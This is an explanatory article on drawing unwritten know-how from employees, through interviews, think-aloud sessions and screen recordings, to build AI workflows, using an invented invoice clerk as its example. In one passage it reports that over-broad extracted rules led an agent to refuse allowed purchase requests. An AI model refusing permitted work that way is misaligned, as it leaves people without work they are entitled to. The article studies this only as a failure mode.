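# Eliciting tacit knowledge from employees to build AI workflows

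## Know-how that is not written down, and why automation needs it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses in their work but has not stated, and may be unable to state in full. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that somebody has put into words, rules, diagrams or data that other people can use. Most jobs use both. For example, an office may have a standard operating procedure (the organisation's written instructions for a task) and a person who has done the task for years and no longer opens the document.

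The mixture of written and unwritten know-how starts to matter when an organisation tries to automate a job with an AI workflow, a sequence of work steps in which AI models do some or all of the reading, deciding and acting. The builders can give the models the written procedure in minutes, but they have to get whatever it leaves out from the people who do the work, by asking them, watching them or studying their past decisions. This is called elicitation.

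In an invented example, a clerk at a manufacturing firm checks supplier invoices before the firm pays them. The written rule is to hold any invoice more than 2% above the purchase order, the document that records what the firm ordered and at what price. The clerk mostly follows this rule. But one haulier adds a fuel surcharge every winter, so the clerk approves its invoices at up to 6% over. Another supplier often delivers less than the firm ordered, so the clerk phones the warehouse to check what arrived before approving its invoices. These habits, which are not in the written procedure, deal with exceptions, meaning cases that the procedure does not cover or covers wrongly.

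### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit" in this sense goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills such as cycling and swimming. A cyclist can stay upright with no idea, or a mistaken one, of how they do it. The often-quoted sentence "we can know more than we can tell" comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966). A programmer can write out only the steps that somebody can state, so a task that people do easily but cannot explain is hard to program. Economists who study automation call this Polanyi's paradox.

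Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness: we attend to a whole by relying on its parts. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Similarly, we recognize a familiar face at a glance, yet any description we give of it would fit millions of other people. Polanyi mentions that the British police of the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even then the picture was only one clue among others. An invoice can likewise look wrong to the clerk before the clerk can say which line is wrong.

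People can also be sincerely mistaken about what they know. Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects learned to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded them, they named the wrong ones. A job-holder's description of their work could be wrong in the same way, so automating a job from that description carries some risk.

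Polanyi argues that neither motion studies nor teaching shows that people can tell everything they know about a skill. A motion study can identify the muscular acts behind a skill, but the performer could already do it before the study and could not describe those acts then. Learning the separate acts also doesn't teach someone how to combine them. Teachers do teach skills, but Polanyi says they rely on the pupil's intelligent effort to work out what the instructions leave open, so the teacher has not told the pupil everything the pupil learns.

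The first answer is more encouraging for automation than it sounds, because it means an outsider may be able to find out at least part of what the performer cannot say. The second is particularly relevant to language models, since they too fill gaps in their instructions, which older software could not do. However, what they fill them with can be wrong.

### Four reasons why know-how stays unsaid

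People use "tacit knowledge" for several situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody has asked. The clerk could explain the haulier's surcharge in a sentence, and it has simply never come up.

Sometimes the knowledge is split among several people, and none of them could state all of it. Suppose a buyer in purchasing agreed the surcharge with the haulier and knows why the limit is 6%. The clerk knows the limit but not the reason, and only the warehouse staff know how the other supplier's deliveries tend to fall short.

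Sometimes employees withhold their know-how. The clerk may prefer not to mention that paying at 6% over breaks the written rule, or may worry about what will happen to their job once this practice is automated.

Sometimes the person cannot put what they know into words. The clerk phones the warehouse, hears that it "should all be there", and decides not to pay yet. When asked why, the clerk can say only that the person on the phone did not sound like they had counted.

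The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of making it explicit. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and a person acquires it by living among the people who have it. The rules of ordinary language are the usual example.

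In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins describes the relational kind as tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping secrets, or they may not realise what you need to know, which he calls "mismatched saliences". What the clerk who was never asked and the clerk who keeps quiet know is therefore relational. Knowledge divided among the buyer, the clerk and the warehouse is relational too, although its name makes it easy to confuse with the collective kind. Those people could probably write the rule down if they met for an hour.

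According to Collins, people could in principle write down relational and somatic knowledge, the latter because scientists could work out what the body is doing even if the person cannot. He says we cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from what we know now would let us do so. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on standards that the baker shares with other people. The clerk's judgement of "should all be there" seems similar, because it depends on knowing how people in that firm talk when they have checked and when they have not.

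Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to an outsider, who has to spend time with the knower to acquire any of them. So nobody can tell in advance how much of a clerk's know-how is the easy, relational kind. His first study, of scientists learning to build a new type of laser, is mildly encouraging because much of what they had to learn in person turned out to be relational. Collins was also writing before modern language models, which absorb a good deal of social usage from text without anyone writing out the rules. Know-how that nobody can write down is therefore no longer necessarily beyond a machine. But models mostly absorb the usage of society at large this way, and a single firm leaves far less text about what it counts as acceptable.

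### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of AI systems ran into this problem half a century ago. Expert systems were programs that reasoned from rules, which a "knowledge engineer" extracted from a human specialist. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reported from his group at Stanford that a program's power came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. Much of that knowledge was private because the expert was unable to share it, not because he was unwilling. Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", which is nearly Polanyi's sentence.

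His opening example is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders at a medical centre in San Francisco. It ran on 55 if-then rules that no medical textbook recorded. The engineers extracted them by working through 100 chosen cases with one lung physiologist. They added rules to the program as they found them, ran more cases, and showed him the wrong diagnoses that followed from what he had told them. The gaps and inconsistencies sometimes surprised or frustrated him. On 150 new cases, the program then agreed with human diagnosis roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strict a match the team required. This took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time.

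That result is impressive, but the case was favourable because the task was narrow, the measurements were numerical and the expert cooperated. Other systems took months or years of such work. An engineer had to work out every rule in conversation with a specialist, and by the 1980s the field was calling this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A textbook chapter, *Learning Linear Causal Models*, traces the idea to Feigenbaum's paper and adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. A 1986 workshop on the problem, planned for some 40 specialists, received about 120 papers.

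### What a language model knows about a trade, and about one firm

Language models have learned from text how accounts departments generally work, including the "three-way match", in which a clerk compares an invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt (the warehouse's record of what arrived). This procedure is standard enough to serve as a test exercise. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, includes an exercise in which the agent must match six supplier invoices line by line, list every discrepancy and post only the invoices that match fully. *GDPval* (2025) draws its test tasks from real work in 44 occupations.

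AI models still have gaps in their general competence. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on professional spreadsheet work, and the best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts. That figure will probably rise as models improve, but a better model has no more access than a worse one to what a firm has never written down. Even what counts as correct can depend on the organisation. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), the right answer for each transaction is the exact entry that the organisation posted in its own ledger.

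*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company SAP Signavio, describes a hypothetical case similar to the clerk's, in which an agent has an invoice that does not match its order. One document allows price deviations below €250 for preferred suppliers. Another requires compliance review for any deviation on medical equipment, whatever the amount. A third covers a subsidiary where the responsible specialist depends on the plant, not the product category. The agent needs all three documents to decide how to handle this one invoice.

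They also measured how much such rules help an agent, in a small test on an invented company. The agent had to decide whether to create ten purchase requests, some of which broke company rules. With no access to the rules, it did the right thing in 30% of runs. When it could search the company's documents for relevant passages, that rose to 70% with one model and 80% with another. When the researchers first broke the documents into single rules, each labelled with where it applied, the figures were 88% and 95%. Document search failed, for example, on a request for notebooks without a cost centre (the budget to be charged). The company required one for every purchase, but the rule was in a finance policy unrelated to notebooks, so the search did not find it.

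The test used only ten scenarios, but the direction of the result is hard to doubt. Its more important limitation for the clerk is that all 11 rules came from documents. Kirchdorfer and colleagues argue that the core difficulty is getting existing knowledge into a usable form, since organisations already have so much of it. But the clerk's two habits are not in any document, so reorganising the files would not uncover them. The researchers do suggest that repeated human decisions could be another source of rules.

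A benchmark from the company Uniphore comes nearer to the clerk's situation. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, had AI models build agents for seven business tasks, one of which was to flag supplier invoices that a human should stop and review. The data available to the builder contained no examples of several types of fault, so the builder had to get the decision rule by questioning a simulated business user. Over all the tasks, the best model at this, Claude Opus 5, drew out 65% of the points it needed, against 83% for human builders. On the invoice task both human attempts scored 0.99 out of 1, while agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72 and varied widely. (Opus 5 did about as well as the humans in one configuration and much worse in others.)

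This test was easier than eliciting knowledge from real employees. The simulated user had the policy documents and would reveal specifics when asked, so the test covers only knowledge that nobody has asked for yet, not reasons an employee has half forgotten or knowledge they can't put into words.

### What the written rule alone would get wrong

Suppose the invented firm builds its AI workflow from the 2% rule alone. In January the haulier bills €4,200 against an order of €4,000. That is 5% over, so the workflow holds an invoice that the clerk would have paid. The same week the other supplier bills €4,000 for 500 parts at €8 each, exactly as ordered. The workflow pays in full even though the warehouse received only 460 parts, so the firm spends €320 on parts that never arrived.

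The late payment is the easier mistake to notice, because the haulier will ring up and complain. The other supplier has no reason to ring, so a team that judges the workflow by complaints will fix the surcharge problem and may never hear about the missing parts.

A model's general knowledge of the trade would help somewhat. The model might well propose a three-way match, which would catch the shortage if the goods receipt was right. But if the warehouse copies the quantity from the supplier's delivery note and counts the parts later, all three documents will show the same wrong quantity. *AGIBenchmark* includes a variant in which someone corrects a goods receipt while the agent is working, but that correction appears in a record the agent can read, whereas in the clerk's firm it comes by phone.

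Partly captured knowledge also causes errors. If somebody adds the line "fuel surcharges up to 6% are acceptable", the workflow will pay them in July, and to every haulier. Most of the remaining errors in the best version of the SAP Signavio test had a similar cause, in that a rule extracted with too broad a scope led the agent to refuse allowed requests. For this reason Kirchdorfer and colleagues store each rule with its conditions and purpose. The clerk can supply the conditions for the surcharge, which are one haulier, the winter months and a ceiling of 6%. To judge whether 6% is still right after fuel prices fall, the firm also needs to know the purpose, and somebody has to ask the buyer for that.

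## Interviewing the people who do the work

An interviewer who has never heard of the clerk's fuel surcharge cannot ask about it by name, so whether the clerk mentions it depends on the kind of question the interviewer asks. Human interviewers mostly use semi-structured interviews, think-aloud sessions, or cognitive task analysis, which is a family of structured interview and observation methods for finding the cues and decisions behind skilled work.

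### Semi-structured interviews

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but follows up on anything interesting. They need a person who does the job and, preferably, the written procedures, so that they can avoid asking about what the documents already explain. They then write up the steps and rules from their notes or a transcript.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005), a manual for interviewers, lists questions for reviewing standard operating procedures with an experienced worker. Some are simple, such as who carries out the procedure and how often. The more useful questions are whether the worker does it differently from the document, and how often they have looked at the document at all. In a project with weather forecasters, this took about five minutes per procedure, though the interviewer generally has to return to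 fill gaps. People may not name any problems with their tools when first asked, because they have worked around them without thinking about them explicitly.

One forecaster in that project explained how she predicted when fog would lift. She counted how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see before they disappeared into the fog. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that formal procedures would be unlikely to allow such a rule, but the forecaster could state it in a sentence.

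In a loose interview, the interviewer can end up supplying the answers. Hoffman reproduces part of an interview with the only expert user of the US Air Force's airlift planning software. Some statements that could have become rules in the new program came from the interviewer, and the expert had merely gone along with them, so the team left them out. An interviewer who asks the clerk, "So you hold everything more than 2% over?" will probably get a yes.

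### Thinking aloud

The worker does a task and says what they are thinking as they go. Analysts transcribe the recording, which they call a protocol, and sort the statements into categories such as goals, observations and hypotheses to build a model of how the worker reasons through that task.

This takes little of the expert's time beyond the task itself, but a lot of the analyst's. Hoffman estimates that each recorded hour takes seven to ten hours to transcribe. Sorting the statements also takes considerable time, and more when researchers who want to make strong claims have a second person sort them independently, typically looking for at least 85% agreement. Hoffman ranks the full procedure among the least efficient ways of getting knowledge from practitioners. It takes less work to have one person run the session while another takes notes, and to look only for the statements that matter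 to the project. Software can now do most of the typing, so his figures are probably too high for today.

The harder problem is that what the clerk can explain depends on which invoices are in the pile. If every invoice matches its order, the clerk will have little to say, and a session in July will contain no winter surcharge. Hoffman advises that difficult cases can reveal more than routine ones, so somebody has to choose the invoices, which is hard without knowing what makes an invoice difficult.

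### The critical decision method

Yates and Feldon (2011) counted over 100 methods of cognitive task analysis in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*. One of the best known, the critical decision method, grew out of interviews with experienced fire commanders. Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe it in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army.

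In Klein and MacGregor's account, these commanders rarely compared options side by side. They recognised a situation as typical, and the usual response came to mind. If they had time, they imagined carrying it out, and they looked for another only if they expected it to fail. Someone who decides this way has no ready list of reasons, so the interviewer starts with a real event and works back to what the person noticed.

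The interviewer first **chooses a real incident**. Klein and MacGregor looked for recent events, usually from the previous three months, in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. Mistakes are also useful. The interviewer could ask the clerk, "Can you think of an invoice this winter that somebody new to your desk would have got wrong?" The clerk remembers one from the haulier, for €2,080 against an order of €2,000.

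If the interviewer instead asks a general question, such as "What do you do when an invoice is higher than the order?", the clerk answers that anything more than 2% over goes on hold. This answer is honest and true of nearly every invoice, but it leaves out the surcharge.

Next the person **tells the whole story**, with as few interruptions as possible. This gives the interviewer an overview and shows that they have come to listen, not to interrogate. The clerk says only that the invoice was 4% over, but it was just the haulier, so it went through.

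The interviewer then goes back over the story to **build a timeline** of what happened and what the person knew at each point. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a US government health agency's guide to the older method behind this one, includes the person's thoughts and perceptions in the timeline as well as physical events. The clerk, for example, opened the invoice, saw that the total was above the limit, looked down the lines, found one for fuel and approved the payment.

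The interviewer **picks out the decision points** in the timeline, the moments when somebody could have acted differently, whether or not the expert considered it at the time. The clerk may not remember deciding anything, but approving this invoice counts as a decision because the written rule was to hold it.

At each of these points, the interviewer **asks about cues and alternatives**. What did you notice? What else could you have done, and why didn't you? Did it remind you of an earlier case? What would a less experienced person have done? The clerk says the fuel charge was on a separate line, this haulier always adds one in winter, and a new colleague would have held the invoice until the haulier rang to complain.

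The interviewer finishes with **"what if" questions**, which change the facts of the incident. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly useful to ask wildland firefighters what might have happened if they had not taken some action, because the answers revealed what the firefighters had expected. When the interviewer asks what would have happened if the same invoice had arrived in July, the clerk says they would have held it. They would also have held it if it had been 7% over or had come from another haulier.

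These answers limit the rule to one haulier and the winter months, with a ceiling of 6%. An interviewer who stopped at the story would have written down only that fuel surcharges are fine. The clerk still cannot explain why the ceiling is 6% but can probably say who would know, so the interviewer also leaves with the buyer's name.

### What the method produces and what it costs

Klein and MacGregor list several products of these interviews, including an inventory of critical cues, a record of how the person's understanding changed during the incident, and the stories people told. In a study of paramedics, the inventory covered the signs they used to recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and it became the basis of a training video. In another project, short case studies of data analysts at work led a sponsor to abandon its plan for an expert system. This was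 also a useful result, since abandoning a plan costs much less than abandoning a finished system.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for office work. First, Klein and MacGregor found critical cues particularly hard to obtain when the expert had decided by rapid recognition, and much of the unspoken skill is in those decisions. Second, the method relies on memory. They report that people remember critical incidents well even after a year or more, but those incidents were vivid and sometimes put lives at stake. A clerk who approves hundreds of invoices a month will not remember a €2,080 one as well. The interviewer can help by bringing a list of invoices that the clerk paid even though they were over the limit. The surcharge would appear many times on that list, whatever the time of year.

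The interview has no fixed length, since Klein and MacGregor adjusted the number of questions to the time people could spare. The analyst's time is easier to estimate. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) give a rule of thumb of 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and they spent about 30 hours analyzing a single medical procedure. A thorough study of a high-stakes task can take far longer. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviews, typically with more than 15 experts, over three to six months.

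Few firms would put that much into studying one clerk's job. There are shorter methods, such as Hoffman's "recent case walkthrough", in which the interviewer asks about the person's latest problem, draws up a timeline, has the person correct it and asks a few questions about each step. This would be a sensible place to start, provided the latest problem is not always a routine one. It still needs a capable interviewer. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* describes the knowledge of how to run these interviews as itself "largely implicit", and its researchers had to study an expert interviewer's transcripts to find out what that person was doing.

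### How much experts leave out

Richard Clark, David Feldon and their colleagues have tried to measure what experts leave out when they explain a task without this kind of help. Most of the work is on surgeons, because surgical training relies on experts explaining procedures to juniors.

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with reputations as outstanding teachers, as they taught colonoscopy to junior doctors. They asked the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and then an analyst asked them structured questions as they went through the film. The team used those interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, such as judging how hard they can push without causing harm. They then checked which of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

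*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test on cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. Three experts again taught the procedure on film, but this time the researchers interviewed three other surgeons to create the "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared three ways of asking trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt into the femoral artery. Of the ten surgeons, four explained the procedure from memory, five explained it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview.

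*Experimental design and analysis strategies* (Feldon, 2007) studied people outside surgery as they designed research and evaluated the results. They could describe their overall strategy clearly but left out about half of the steps they had taken.

| Task | Steps left out | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy (Sullivan and colleagues) | 39–54% of what to do; 50–74% of how to do it | 57–75% |
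| Cricothyrotomy (2014 study) | 51% of what to do; 87% of how to do it | 73% |
| Femoral shunt (Clark and colleagues) | – | nearly 70% |
| Research design (Feldon) | at least 48% | – |

People in this field often reduce these results to one number. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task, and *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* repeats this as a recall of about 30%. The surgical studies agree fairly well, but 70% is more precise than their evidence supports. The cricothyrotomy list contained only five decisions. In the colonoscopy study, the checklist came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst, so the count excludes anything they all missed.

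The percentages also give every omission equal weight. The colonoscopy checklist includes obtaining the patient's consent and lubricating the instrument, which a teacher might skip because they are obvious, and which a language model would already know about. The decisions matter more to someone building an AI workflow. In both studies that also counted steps, experts left out a larger share of the decisions than of the steps. But in the colonoscopy study, experts on average failed to explain how to carry out a step as often as they left out a decision, and in the cricothyrotomy study they did so more often. I would not expect exactly the same figures for a clerk, but Feldon's result makes it hard to argue that only manual skills have this problem.

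### What better questions and more experts recover

In the cricothyrotomy study, the expert surgeons covered about 40% of the 46 steps while teaching. When an interviewer simply asked them to recall the procedure, they reached 44%. With structured prompting they reached 66%, or about 31 steps on average. This suggests that asking people to try again barely helps. Specific questions recover much more, though the surgeons still missed about a third of the steps on average.

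Clark and colleagues found that one structured interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided accounts several surgeons had given. This suggests that a structured interview with one expert is better than unaided accounts from several. The evidence is weak, however, because the surgeon they interviewed may just have been good at explaining.

More experts should help once the questions are good, because different people miss different things. Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields that puts the number needed at two to five. The invented firm has only one clerk, so the other interviewees would have to be whoever covers the clerk's holidays or whoever had the job before.

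Some evidence suggests that the recovered knowledge is worth having. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which training built on cognitive task analysis had a large advantage (0.87 standard deviations). But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier comparisons did not separate the source of the content from the design of the lessons, so better teaching may explain part of the gain. Interviews are also not necessarily the best source. In a test with mathematics tutors, reported in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) got better results from guidance that a language model inferred from experts' behaviour than from guidance the experts had put into words.

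### Why accounts go wrong

The usual explanation for the omissions is that practice makes a skill automatic. A beginner goes through the steps consciously. After years of repetition, the steps blend together and need no attention, so the expert works faster but can no longer recall each step when describing the task. As Sullivan and colleagues stress, the surgeons were trying to be complete and did not notice the gaps.

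People also give reasons that are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments and concluded that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes. When somebody asks why we did something, we infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In the best-known example, shoppers compared pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason.

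For automation, an invented reason is more dangerous than a gap in the explanation. The firm may notice a gap when the workflow meets a case it has no rule for, but an invented reason becomes a rule that looks sensible. If the clerk said that the haulier's invoices go through because the haulier is reliable, the firm would have a workflow that approves overcharges from every reliable supplier. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) found that researchers' explanations of their own problem-solving were largely inaccurate, and that inaccurate statements were more frequent where the thinking was more abstract, such as when they were assessing a situation.

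### When to believe what people say

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence shows what happens when researchers ask people about things they never paid attention to. They argue that people can report information they were attending to at the time, but otherwise have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

Interviewers get more reliable reports during a task than long afterwards, because people quickly forget what they were thinking. Reports about a particular case are also more reliable than reports about how someone generally works, since a general answer may be pieced together from a few remembered cases or from what the person believes the procedure to be. People report what they were looking at more reliably than they report their motives. Ericsson and Simon argue that thinking aloud changes how people think only if it makes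 them report things they would not otherwise have attended to.

They add a useful test of whether an answer comes from memory. Suppose a researcher asks someone whether they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. A yes is poor evidence, because the person could say it without remembering anything. If they name a specific goal that fits both the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, the answer is much harder to explain except as a real memory. The clerk who mentions a separate line for fuel on a particular invoice has given a specific answer like this, and anyone can check it against the invoice.

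The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often have no access to their reasons, and that people have less to report as a process becomes automatic. But the dispute continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment because they failed to identify what introspection was supposed to be about.

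The critical decision method does well by Ericsson and Simon's standards in that the interviewer asks about a particular case, but badly in that the interview may take place months later. "What if" questions are riskier still, since they are about something that never happened. When the clerk says that a fuel surcharge in July would go on hold, the clerk is predicting a choice they may never have had to make. The interviewer should look up what the clerk did with the haulier's invoices last July before anybody turns the answer into a rule.

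## Recording work on the screen

Some firms record employees' work on the screen as well as asking about it. By spring, a clerk has forgotten most of the invoices they approved in January, but recording software would still have every click, including any that contradict what the clerk says about their habits. AI models can now turn some of these recordings into instructions for an agent.

### System logs, background recording and demonstrations

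Process mining uses the logs that a firm's systems already keep. Each time somebody receives, holds, approves or pays an invoice, the accounts system stores the event with a time and a user name. Process mining software joins up the events for each invoice and counts the routes that invoices take. In the clerk's firm, it could find years of over-limit payments to one haulier, nearly all in winter. But it could not show what the clerk did between opening an invoice and approving it.

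Task mining software fills that gap by recording clicks, keystrokes and screens while an employee works, then reconstructing the steps of the task from them. The firm would see the clerk scroll past the total, stop at the line for fuel and then approve.

In a recorded demonstration, the employee starts a recording, does one task and stops the recording. A multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text, then uses the recording to write instructions for an agent. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* does this on a Mac. Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026) gives its release date as 18 June 2026. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a similar feature for Claude that limits each recording to about ten minutes.

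These methods also differ in which invoices they cover. The system log includes all of them, but in little detail. Task mining captures only those that arrive while the recorder is on. A demonstration includes only what the clerk thinks is worth showing, so it probably omits habits the clerk would not mention in an interview.

### From clicks to instructions

Most recorders save a screenshot with each click or keystroke. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese company Baidu, takes the screenshot just before each action to show what the person was looking at when they acted. Because the position of a click means little unless you know what was there, *Work2Skill* (2026) also records the names that programs give their buttons and fields, where these are available. The log can then show that someone clicked "Approve" as well as where they clicked. These logs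 are long, averaging 5,831 actions per session in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which recorded 48 workers. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls reduced the average to 981.

Next the software tries to remove private data. Screens show whatever is open, which can include bank details and colleagues' messages. Verses Over Variables' *How to create skills using screen recordings* describes a recording made in a live database that captured every record the writer scrolled past. The simplest remedy is to cover private items with opaque boxes, but the software has to find those items first. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy protection for agents that read screens, models were good at noticing that a screenshot contained something private but much worse at finding each item and labelling it correctly.

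Masking can also hide the knowledge the recording was meant to capture. If a black box covers every supplier's name, the recording can't show that the fuel surcharge is acceptable from only one haulier. *CAPED* (2026), a redaction system for agents that operate phones, replaces names with placeholders such as PERSON_1, so a model can match a person in the task description to the same person on the screen. If the haulier that adds a surcharge every winter appeared as SUPPLIER_7 throughout, the recording would still show the clerk's pattern, though somebody would have to restore the real name before the workflow could use it.

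The software then cuts the recording into tasks, which is difficult when the clerk answers an email halfway through an invoice. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) starts a new chunk after any gap of three hours or more, then has a model infer what the person was doing from ten screenshots at a time. Wang and colleagues compare consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and cut where the picture changes sharply. A model then merges neighbouring pieces that belong together, since otherwise zooming in on a page could count as a new task. Errors at this stage carry through to the final result. In two of the logs in *Identifying candidate routines for Robotic Process Automation from unsegmented UI logs* (2020), the software failed to detect where one routine ended and the next began, so it merged them in pairs and found 50 segments instead of 100.

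Next it groups tasks that are versions of the same routine. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (2025) collects all the runs of each routine and derives one model of the steps from them. *Log2Plan* (2025) reduced 21 hours of activity collected over three weeks to labelled patterns that an agent could search.

The clerk's rarer habits are most likely to disappear during grouping. *Discovering executable routine specifications from user interaction logs* (2021) describes the classic approach, in which software filters out apparent slips such as misclicks, looks for routines that occur often, and picks those that a script could repeat. The 2020 study counted a pattern only if it occurred in at least a tenth of the segments. Something the clerk does for one invoice in 200 is far below that threshold, and the software may not distinguish it from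 a mistake.

Each group then becomes either training data or a written procedure. *CUA-Suite* (2026) is an example of training data, with about 55 hours of expert recordings covering 10,000 tasks in 87 applications. One clerk will not produce that much data, so a firm is more likely to want a procedure, which the clerk can also read and correct. Several AI companies call such a procedure a "skill", a text file of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The model that writes the procedure has to decide which details apply to the task in general and which apply only to the recorded case. In Work2Skill, the model is instructed to replace specific inputs with descriptions, and to keep the rules, the order of the steps and the checks that show the task is finished.

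Finally, an agent does the task. Older automation scripts followed fixed rules and could break when a button moved. An agent running OmegaUse-SOP looks at the current screen, chooses an action for the current step, and compares the result with the screenshot from the demonstration. If they differ in a way that matters, a person can tell it to continue, retry or stop. But agents do not have to copy the employee's clicks. Wang and colleagues found that agents wrote programs for nearly every task, even design work that people did by eye. That may be fine for invoices, where following the clerk's rules matters more than using the same menus.

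### The first tests with multimodal models

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) begins with companies that had tried the older scripts. One large business paid a vendor $150,000 and consultants $100,000 to automate a single invoice-processing workflow. Getting the system running took a year, partly because the workflow was hard to define accurately. The system was 60% accurate at first and reached 95% after six months of corrections. Five people could then do the work of 20, but two employees had to monitor the system because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The company decided not to automate anything else this way.

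The researchers' alternative, ECLAIR, had GPT-4 learn from recordings of people doing 30 tasks on websites. Given only a description of the task, GPT-4 wrote procedures that were good enough to follow 60% of the time. Adding screenshots raised this to 90%, and adding a log of clicks and keystrokes raised it to 93%. Carrying out the tasks was much harder. An agent completed 40% of them with a written procedure and 17% without one. It usually chose the right next step but often could not find the right thing to click.

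The same group then built a larger test, *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024), from 2,928 recordings of 13 people doing 598 web tasks. The procedures GPT-4 wrote included 88% of the steps in the human-written ones, but about a fifth of its steps were not in the human version. Many of these were plausible inventions, such as going to a page that was already open. These steps look sensible enough to go unnoticed, like the reasons people invent in interviews.

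GPT-4 could generally tell whether a recorded task had reached its goal, scoring 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored only 0.27 at judging whether the person had followed a procedure exactly. This is a serious weakness for elicitation, because the firm most needs to find where experienced clerks depart from the written rule.

These recordings were also easy, with the average task taking 37 seconds and about eight steps. The researchers had no access to real company data because of privacy concerns.

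### Results from 2025 and 2026

Models have since become much better at operating software, so the 40% figure is out of date. Later studies have mostly examined how much a recording adds to what a model can already do.

Wang and colleagues used a model to check the procedures derived from their 48 workers' recordings. It classed 93% of the steps as matching the recorded actions and 84% as distinct from the steps next to them, and the researchers' own checks largely agreed. This is progress, because the sessions were far longer than those in WONDERBREAD. But a step can match the recorded actions without explaining why the worker took them.

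Xiao and colleagues worked with a power company on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar installations. Three models given only instructions completed one, two and three of the tasks. Given procedures made from an expert's demonstration, all three models completed all five. However, the researchers counted a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded, and a firm paying invoices needs a stricter standard. When they gave one of the models the raw record of clicks, without first having a model explain each step, it completed only two tasks.

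These procedures came from both recordings and rules that people added by hand. Xiao and colleagues included the manual stage because screenshots and clicks do not reveal everything an expert relies on, such as the conventions of a field. One expert saw the agent keep an old value from the demonstration when the user had asked for a new one, and added a rule that the user's value takes priority. The five-out-of-five result therefore reflects recording combined with an expert's corrections.

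Work2Skill is the larger test, with 350 demonstrations and four models. On 64 office and everyday tasks, GPT-5.5 fully completed 23% without help and 48% with a skill made from a recording. Opus 4.8 went from 42% to 50%. Those skills came from demonstrations of the same tasks the agent then did, so the researchers also tested the agents on tasks with changed details, such as a flight's destination and date. On these, skills raised GPT-5.5's completion rate from 38% to 47% and Opus 4.8's from 45% to 55%. The gains on changed tasks matter most to a firm, because the details of its work, such as those on an invoice, differ each time.

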